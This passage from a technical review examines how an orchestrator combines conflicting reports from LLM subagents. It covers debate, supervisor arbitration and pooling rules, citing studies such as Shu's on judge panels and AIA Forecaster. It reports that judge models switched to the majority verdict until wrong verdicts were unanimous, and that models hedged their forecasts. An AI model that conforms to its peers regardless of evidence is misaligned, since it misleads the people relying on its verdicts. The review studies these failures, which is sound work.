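In *Learning from Self-Debate*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) add each agent's own critique to the counting model. After reading the answers, an agent also adds some weight to the one it finds most convincing. Suppose the critique adds one count, which goes to the correct answer with probability 0.8. The expected belief after one round is then (3 + 3 + 0.8) / (5 + 5 + 1) = 0.618 instead of 0.6. The critique raises the expected belief only if its probability of favoring the correct answer is higher than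 the agent's existing belief in that answer. The gains also shrink each round, because each critique adds the same amount to a larger total.

To improve the critique, Liu and colleagues trained a model on pairs of its own conflicting solutions and rewarded it for reaching the right final answer. They had five copies debate for one round on four sets of mathematics problems. With ordinary training, debate among copies of Qwen3-8B scored 0.6 points below a vote. With the new training, it scored 4.9 points above a vote of the same trained copies, so the gain can't come only from better first answers. Mathematics suits this method because a program can check the answers during training. A company could also train a model this way on code that has tests, but not as easily on finding the cause of a rare outage.

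#### Debating only when the leader is unsure

In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026), one agent, the leader, first answers alone. If the token probabilities in its answer suggest that it is unsure, it consults a peer that challenges the answer, then one that offers support, then an expert, stopping as soon as it is confident enough. Only the leader revises its answer, which removes the symmetry that the martingale proof relies on.

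Token probabilities are an imperfect measure of confidence, but low ones were a useful warning of wrong answers here. In 2,000 answers to mathematics problems, accuracy was 85.5% when the least likely token of the final answer had a probability of at least 0.99, and 50.9% when that probability was below 0.5.

The neutrality theorem no longer applies without the symmetry, but that doesn't show that consultation helps. To prove that it does, Yoa and colleagues assume that seeing a correct peer makes the leader more likely to be right, which is the main point in dispute.

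The table compares the three methods on the tests described, in percent. The first row gives averages over the eight test sets that Zhu and colleagues report, two of which are also part of a third set.

| Method | Model | Vote | Ordinary debate | Changed debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied answers and stated confidence | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.6 | 69.1 | 75.1 |
| Trained critique | Qwen3-8B | 54.2 | 53.6 | 61.6 |
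| Debate only when the leader is unsure | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 86.4 | 74.8 | 87.2 |

In the last row, the method beat voting by only 4 questions out of 500, so its main benefit is that it used fewer tokens, about 1,100 per question compared with 5,200 for a vote of seven and 11,800 for ordinary debate. In the second row, about 2.5 points of the improvement come from better first answers, since a vote of the trained copies scored 56.7%.

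### Agreement can rise without accuracy

*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026) tested whether agreement after a debate is a sign that the answer is right, as an orchestrator might assume. Shu used seven models from seven companies as judges, including Claude Haiku, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6. They judged whether each of 600 pieces of code was correct, which Shu could check by running the code. The judges first voted without seeing one another's verdicts. In each of three further rounds, they saw the other judges' verdicts and short excerpts of their reasoning.

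On the 291 pieces of code with usable answers in every round, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round, while accuracy changed by less than one point. When judges changed their verdicts, 96.3% of the changes were to the majority verdict they had seen. By the last round, every wrong decision was unanimous. An orchestrator that used the share of votes as its confidence would have become almost certain of its wrong answers as well as its right ones.

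The debate also made it harder for the orchestrator to spot likely errors. In the first vote on all 600 pieces, the majority was right 65.3% of the time when the judges split 4 to 3 and 85.5% of the time otherwise. After the debate, hardly any votes were close.

Shu then tested how much of this agreement came from the arguments by changing what the judges saw before they voted again:

| What the judges saw | Share of the debate's rise in unanimity |
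|---|---|
| Random verdicts with stock justifications | 69% |
| Nothing from their peers | 79.6% |
| Their peers' verdicts without reasons | 91.5% |
| Their peers' verdicts and reasons | 100% |

Most of the agreement appeared when the judges looked again on their own, so conformity can't explain all of it. But the judges were open to influence, since 89.5% of their changes followed the majority when they saw random verdicts. Showing them reasons as well as verdicts raised unanimity by only 4.3 percentage points over showing verdicts alone.

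These figures describe the easier cases. Shu had to drop a piece of code whenever a judge's response was unusable, and this happened more often when the judges disagreed. After the first exchange, 31.1% of the dropped pieces had started with a 4 to 3 split, compared with 3.7% of those that remained. One judge caused most of the failures, but the same pattern appeared without that judge, with unanimity among the other six rising from 55.4% to 95.3%.

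*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) found that newer and larger models changed their answers much less. Groups of two or three models debated 50 questions about political and social issues. The debaters included three GPT-5.6 models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. Between 92.2% and 96.6% of the final choices were the same as the first ones.

The two results are compatible because a panel can lose most of its disagreement even if each member rarely changes its verdict. In Shu's first debate round, the judges changed only 11.8% of their verdicts, or about 240 of 2,037. These changes made about 160 more decisions unanimous, because many of them needed only one or two judges to switch.

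In Qian's experiment, the wording of the instructions affected what the agents said far more than what they chose. When told to seek common ground, they reported strong agreement in 70.7% to 96.3% of replies, compared with 9.5% to 19.3% when told to test one another's positions. An orchestrator should therefore compare the agents' answers before and after a debate rather than rely on how much agreement they express.

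The models' confidence also changed little. Qian could read the token probabilities of Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, and once either model had stated a choice, its probability for that choice stayed close to 1. After a peer objected, that probability rose by only 3.0 points for Qwen and fell by only 1.3 points for Inkling. However, in 46 of 55 cases, an objection lowered Qwen's most likely rating of its own earlier argument from "completely agree" to "mostly agree".

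Opinion questions have no correct answers, so this experiment can't show whether the agents were right to keep their positions. Several of Shu's judges were models from 2026, but most of those were small or fast. Neither experiment settles whether debate makes the strongest current models more accurate.

Other studies suggest that debate often fails to correct initial errors. *Judging with Many Minds* (2025) found that when a critic challenged a judge's decisions, the judge's biases grew sharply after the first exchange and stayed higher in later rounds. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) reports that in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), a study of logic puzzles, weak models corrected only 3.6% of biased positions during debate. In Hu and colleagues' panels of seven agents, usually either all seven were right after a few rounds or none were.

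### Order effects and repeated evidence

The result of a debate isn't a fixed function of the agents' first reports, so the axioms for pooling rules apply to debate only loosely. But an orchestrator can still check whether the order of the steps affects the answer.

When agents speak one after another, the speaking order can easily change the answer they agree on. Suppose three of five agents privately favor a leak and two favor a race condition. Each agent follows the earlier speakers if there are at least two and they all agree. If two agents that favor a leak speak first, all five say "leak", but if the two that favor a race condition speak first, all five say "race condition". A vote on the same private views before the debate would have gone 3 to 2 for a leak in any order.

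Direct tests of order effects are rare. When Yoa and colleagues shuffled the order in which the leader consulted its peers, accuracy averaged 86.9%, compared with 87.2% for the fixed order. The small difference is reassuring, but their method stops early on easy questions, and average accuracy can stay stable even when answers to individual questions change.

In Shu's experiment, the timing of evidence had a larger effect. Shu replaced one judge's vote on each piece of code with the result of a partial test, and repeated this for each of the seven judges. Replacing a vote before the debate corrected the panel's decision in 8 of 2,037 cases and changed no other decisions. Replacing one after any round of debate changed none. Voting isn't Bayesian updating, so this doesn't test external Bayesianity itself, but an orchestrator that can run tests should still do so before its subagents start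 to discuss the answer.

Repeated debate can also count the same evidence many times. In the model of Choi and colleagues, an agent adds all five answers to its counts in every round, even if nobody has learned anything since the last round. Suppose each agent starts with counts of 3 for the right answer and 2 against, and three of the five answers are right in each of ten rounds. The counts grow to 33 and 22. The agent's belief in the right answer is still 0.6, but it is now much harder to change. Before the debate, new evidence worth five counts for the right answer would have raised the belief to 8/10 = 0.8. After ten rounds, the same evidence raises it only to 38/60 = 0.63.

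Ideal Bayesian agents would avoid this because they would expect their peers to repeat themselves and would learn nothing when they did. Subagents can come closer to this ideal if they exchange findings with their sources. If two subagents cite the same log entry, the orchestrator can see that it is one piece of evidence.

After the debate, the revised reports rest on shared evidence, so multiplying them would count that evidence several times. To use the multiplicative pool, the orchestrator has to collect the reports before the agents talk.

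## Arbitration by a supervising model

An orchestrator can also settle a conflict by giving the subagents' reports to another model, which decides the answer. The subagents never read one another's work, so they can't copy it as they could in the debate experiments.

Take the server log without a time zone again. One subagent read the times as Greenwich time and gave a memory leak a probability of 0.9, while another read them as local time and gave it 0.3. There are four main ways to reach a decision:

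- A supervisor picks one report, so the answer is 0.9 or 0.3.
- A supervisor reads both reports and the reasoning behind them, then writes its own probability.
- A supervisor notices that the reports differ only about the time zone, looks up the server's settings, and then writes a probability.
- A fixed program merges the numbers. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, an average gives 0.7.

### Supervisors tested on ten forecasts per question

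*AIA Forecaster* compares these designs on forecasts of real events. The system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, runs OpenAI's o3 model ten times on each question. Each run searches the news independently and returns a probability with its reasoning. The table shows results on 498 questions from ForecastBench. The last column gives the share of questions on which the final forecast was more accurate than all ten original forecasts.

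| Method | Brier score | Better than all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor that investigates disagreements | 0.1125 | 3.8% |
| Median | 0.1138 | 0% |
| Simple mean | 0.1140 | 0% |
| Supervisor that only reads | 0.1168 | 0.6% |
| Supervisor that picks one forecast | 0.1191 | 0% |

The supervisor that picked one forecast did hardly better than a random choice, which scored 0.1199. Picking discards useful information even when the supervisor has some ability to spot the better report. Suppose two subagents report 0.9 and 0.4, and the supervisor thinks there is a 60% chance that the first has the right probability and a 40% chance that the second does. The event's probability is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.7. Reporting 0.7 gives a better expected Brier score (0.21) than picking 0.9 (0.25).

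The supervisor that only read the reports did worse than the mean of the forecasts, even though it could have returned that mean. Its reasoning showed that it gave outlying forecasts too much weight.

The best supervisor reads the ten lines of reasoning and lists the points on which they disagree. It then searches for facts that could settle them, such as how often similar events have happened. Finally, it writes a new probability and rates its confidence in the change as high, medium or low. The system replaces the mean with the new probability only if that confidence is high.

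The last column of the table suggests that the searches sometimes found something new. On about 19 questions, the investigating supervisor's forecast was more accurate than all ten individual forecasts. A mean can never achieve this, because a forecast has to fall outside the range of the ten to beat them all, and a mean always lies within it.

However, unlike the supervisor that only read, this one could search, and the system used its answer only when it was highly confident. The confidence requirement could account for some of the gain. To separate the two effects, one would have to apply the same requirement to the supervisor that only read, using the mean whenever that supervisor was not highly confident.

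The investigating supervisor's lead over the mean is also small, at 0.0015. The paper gives two scores for what it describes as the same baseline, a single forecast drawn at random. The baseline scores 0.1182 in the comparison of averages and 0.1199 in the comparison of supervisors. Random draws could explain the gap, but it is larger than the supervisor's lead. When each method is measured against the baseline from its own comparison, the investigating supervisor improves the score by 0.0074, the mean by 0.0042, the reading supervisor by 0.0031 and the picking supervisor by 0.0008. The methods rank the same by raw score and by improvement over the baseline, but the size of the best supervisor's advantage is uncertain.

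### A fixed correction gained more

A much simpler step helped more than any supervisor. The ten forecasts were too cautious, which *AIA Forecaster* attributes to a habit of hedging that models probably acquire in training. A model might report 0.6, for example, when the evidence supports 0.85. A fixed formula extremizes the mean:

corrected log-odds = √3 × log-odds of the mean

This turns 0.7 into 0.81 and leaves 0.5 unchanged. The factor comes from Neyman and Roughgarden's worst-case analysis, though they applied it to an estimate's distance from the prior rather than to its log-odds.

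The correction improved the mean's score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a gain more than four times the investigating supervisor's. Averaging the log-odds first and then multiplying by √3 did almost as well, at 0.1085. When the researchers fitted the correction to a different set of questions, the score was 0.1104, so part of the gain depends on how well the factor suits the questions.

The full system, which uses both the investigating supervisor and the correction, also scored 0.1076, so the supervisor brought no further gain in the published scores once the mean had been corrected. This may be because both steps fix the same fault, overly cautious forecasts. A supervisor that settles a disagreement will often move such a forecast toward 0 or 1, which the correction already does.

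The formula makes forecasts more extreme whether or not they deserve more confidence. If the mean is 0.6 and the event doesn't happen, the correction raises the forecast to 0.67 and the squared error from 0.36 to 0.45. It would also have made the forecasts in Douven's study less accurate, because they were already too extreme.

Averaging the system's forecasts with those of another source helped when that source had information of its own. On 1,610 questions from a busy prediction market, the system scored 0.126 and the market price scored 0.111 (lower is better). A weighted average of the two, with about a third of the weight on the system, scored 0.106. On the market questions in ForecastBench, where the system was already better than the price, the same method scored 0.079, slightly worse than the system's 0.075.

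### A merger that reads written analyses

Zhou and Chan (2026), in *ORCH*, describe an orchestrator for multiple-choice and mathematics questions. They call it deterministic because it follows fixed rules and runs its models at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model choose its most probable next token every time. But a language model still does the merging:

1. A model splits the question into three parts, which typically check the underlying concept, eliminate options and test the answer for consistency.
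2. GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-chat and Grok 2 each take one part. They write an analysis of about 500 words and end with a provisional answer.
3. One of these models, usually GPT-4o mini, reads the three analyses and gives a single answer, which need not be one that any of them proposed.

No step uses probabilities. For comparison, Zhou and Chan had the three models answer each question directly and took the majority answer, which a fixed program can find by counting votes. The table shows percent accuracy on 300 questions from each benchmark.

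| Benchmark | Best single model | Majority vote | ORCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge, four options) | 76.7 | 74.0 | 81.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder questions, ten options) | 55.7 | 50.7 | 73.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 44.0 | 39.7 | 94.0 |

ORCH's lead over the best single model is statistically significant on MMLU-Pro and GSM8K but not on MMLU. In Choi and colleagues' debate experiments, by contrast, a central agent that collected the other agents' answers did worse than a vote.

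ORCH's models also did much more work, so these figures don't show that a model merges answers better than a vote. Each single model answered in about 0.6 to 1.6 seconds on average, which leaves little time for written reasoning, while ORCH took 11 to 18 seconds. GPT-4o mini, the usual merger, solved 27.7% of the mathematics problems on its own, so most of the improvement there probably came from working through the problems in writing. A fairer test would let each model write a full analysis before the vote, or let a single model use as much text as ORCH does.

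Zhou and Chan also tried three variations:

- Without Grok 2, accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from 73.3% to 70.0%.
- A version that assigned the splitting and merging to whichever models had recently done best scored 75.3% on MMLU-Pro and 82.0% on MMLU, but they found neither gain statistically significant.
- Adding a second sample from the merger and a shuffled order of options to that version lowered its score on MMLU-Pro to 74.0% and raised the time per question from 20 to 89 seconds.

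The version that assigns roles by recent results needs feedback after each question on whether its answer was right. In an outage, that feedback may arrive days later or never. This version also gives recent questions more weight, so the order of past incidents can affect which model merges the reports on the next one.

### What deployed systems do with conflicting findings

Anthropic's research feature resembles the investigating supervisor. According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), a lead agent plans the work and creates subagents that search different aspects of a question in parallel. The lead agent combines their findings and decides whether it needs more research, in which case it can create more subagents. Once it has enough information, a separate agent matches the claims to their sources.

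In Anthropic's own evaluation, a team with Claude Opus 4 in the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents did 90.2% better than Claude Opus 4 alone. This is only weak evidence about how well the lead agent handles conflicts. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance, and Anthropic concludes that such teams work mainly because they use enough tokens on the problem.

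*Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026) announced two approaches, Critique and Council, for Researcher, the research agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot. In Critique, GPT writes a report and Claude then checks its structure, completeness and citations (Microsoft, *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*). Claude reviews a single draft, so there are no independent reports to merge. Claude could easily miss an error that both models tend to make.

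Microsoft's Council runs GPT and Claude separately on the same question and keeps both full reports. It adds a "cover letter" (*Auto Critique and Model Council features in Researcher (Frontier program)*) that shows where the models agree, where they diverge and what each contributes, and the user then decides. This preserves the disagreement, but it only helps if the user has time to read the reports and can judge them. Perplexity's Model Council instead has another model resolve the conflicts between three models and write one answer, according to *Perplexity Launches Model Council to Cross-Validate AI Answers Across Top Models*.

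None of these descriptions includes a step that carries the subagents' probabilities through to the final answer. Losing those probabilities matters most when the orchestrator has to act on the result. In the outage example, a supervisor's summary could correctly state that agents A and B both ranked a leak as the most likely cause, but omit that each gave it only 0.5. If the orchestrator starts repairs at a probability of 0.7, that summary doesn't contain enough information to decide whether to act.

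Research on training orchestrators has the same gap. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) reviews 84 papers, benchmarks and systems available by May 4, 2026. The two reviewed methods that train the merging step both rely on a language model's summary, which Zhang calls "lossy and uncalibrated". None of the 84 entries has a merger that explicitly models the uncertainty in the subagents' claims, as a Bayesian merger would. Zhang alone selected the entries and doesn't claim that they cover the whole field. Outside the review, Papamarkou and colleagues have proposed a Bayesian orchestrator, and Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues have tested a method that multiplies calibrated probabilities. The review is therefore better evidence that trained orchestrators lack such a merger than that nobody has built one.

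### How arbiters fare on the consistency properties

A supervisor that picks one report at a time is a dictatorial rule only if it always copies the same agent. If its choice can change with the reports, it loses that rule's guarantee of marginalization and external Bayesianity.

For example, suppose the supervisor always picks the agent that gives the highest probability to any one answer. With the causes in the order memory leak, race condition, API change, the reports are:

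- Agent A: (0.55, 0.35, 0.10)
- Agent B: (0.10, 0.45, 0.45)

The supervisor picks A, so the leak gets a probability of 0.55. If the orchestrator asks only "leak or not", B gives 0.9 to "not a leak". The supervisor now picks B, and the leak gets 0.10. This violates marginalization, because combining the other outcomes into "not a leak" should not change the leak's probability.

The supervisor's choice between the same reports also violates external Bayesianity. Suppose a log entry rules out the API change. If the supervisor has already picked A, the probability of a leak rises to 0.55/0.90 = 0.61. If the agents update before the supervisor picks, A gives the leak 0.61, but B gives the race condition 0.45/0.55 = 0.82, so the supervisor picks B and the probability of a leak is 0.18.

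Picking one agent's answer preserves independence if the supervisor copies that agent's whole joint distribution. If every agent treats two events as independent, the copied distribution does too. Picking no longer preserves independence if the supervisor takes the probability of one event from agent A and the probability of another from agent B, and the combined probabilities may not be coherent.

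A language model that writes its own probabilities guarantees none of the three properties, even at temperature 0. That setting at best makes the same prompt produce the same answer, but listing the causes or reports in a different order changes the prompt, so the answer can change too. Zhou and Chan shuffled the options to try to reduce this kind of sensitivity. Instructing the model to apply the logarithmic pool would restore external Bayesianity if it calculated correctly, but ordinary code can do the calculation more reliably.

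The impossibility theorems show that no reasonable fixed rule has all three properties either. But with the linear or the logarithmic pool, the kind of inconsistency to expect is known in advance, and an orchestrator that uses an arbiter instead loses that predictability.

A better defense of arbiters is that the theorems concern rules that use only the reported probabilities, while a supervisor can also read the subagents' reasons and look for more evidence. The supervisor may therefore be right to give different answers when questions are grouped differently, as a Bayesian orchestrator sometimes does, but nothing ensures that a language model's answers are consistent with one another.

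An orchestrator can test this on old incidents by changing only the presentation. It can group the causes differently, reverse the order of the reports, or supply a shared finding before the reports in one run and after them in another. It should also repeat the original prompt several times to see how much the answer varies by chance. If reversing the reports changes the answer by more than that, the supervisor is responding to their order, which carries no evidence.

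The supervisor is also a single point of failure. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed four kinds of multi-agent system and attributed only 32.4% of failures to the agents that carried out the tasks and most of the rest to orchestrators. Models that reason at length often did badly as orchestrators because the accumulated text crowded their context. These failures concerned planning and assigning work, not merging probabilities, but reading long reasoning from ten subagents could crowd a supervisor's context in the same way.

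### When a new fact is worth more

The time-zone example shows what a supervisor can gain by investigating. If Greenwich time is twice as likely as local time, the weighted average is 0.7, with an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. No other way of merging the reports gives a better expected score.

Now suppose the supervisor looks up the server's settings. With probability 2/3 it learns that the times are Greenwich time and reports 0.9, which has an expected score of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Otherwise it reports 0.3, with an expected score of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The overall expectation is

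2/3 × 0.09 + 1/3 × 0.21 = 0.13

This improvement is far larger than the typical gap between two pooling rules, but it depends on the disagreement coming from a fact that someone can check. If A and B have read the same logs and differ only in their priors, another search may find nothing relevant, leaving the supervisor to guess.

In the forecasting tests, evidence also mattered more than how the answers were merged. On the 498 questions, agents without search scored 0.1230, compared with 0.1140 for the mean of agents that could search. *AIA Forecaster* also reports a live test on 64 market questions that were still open. The system scored 0.100 with search but 0.361 without it, and the latter is worse than always answering 50%. The individual agents did most of the searching, so the results support gathering evidence in general more than giving that job to a supervisor.

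When a supervisor is tested on questions that have already been resolved, its searches on the disputed point might also reveal the outcome. The researchers estimated that 1.65% of search results revealed later information. Assuming the worst about the affected questions changed the score by 0.0007, but they ran this check without the supervisor step. Because 0.0007 is almost half of the supervisor's lead over the mean, the check would be worth repeating with the supervisor's searches included.

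A supervisor can also count evidence twice if it finds a log entry that the subagents had already taken into account. It therefore needs to know which sources they used, and a short summary may leave these out.

The orchestrator can reduce both this risk and the loss of consistency by dividing the work between the supervisor and a fixed program. The supervisor finds the point in dispute, looks for the missing fact and reports what it found, where, and how strongly the evidence favors each cause. The program then updates the merged distribution, as Papamarkou and colleagues propose. If the search finds nothing, the merged distribution stays unchanged, much as the AIA Forecaster keeps the mean when its supervisor is unsure.

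The supervisor must also decide when to stop searching. Zhang found no method that trains an orchestrator to make this decision. The systems in Zhang's review stopped after a fixed number of steps or when an outside check confirmed the answer.
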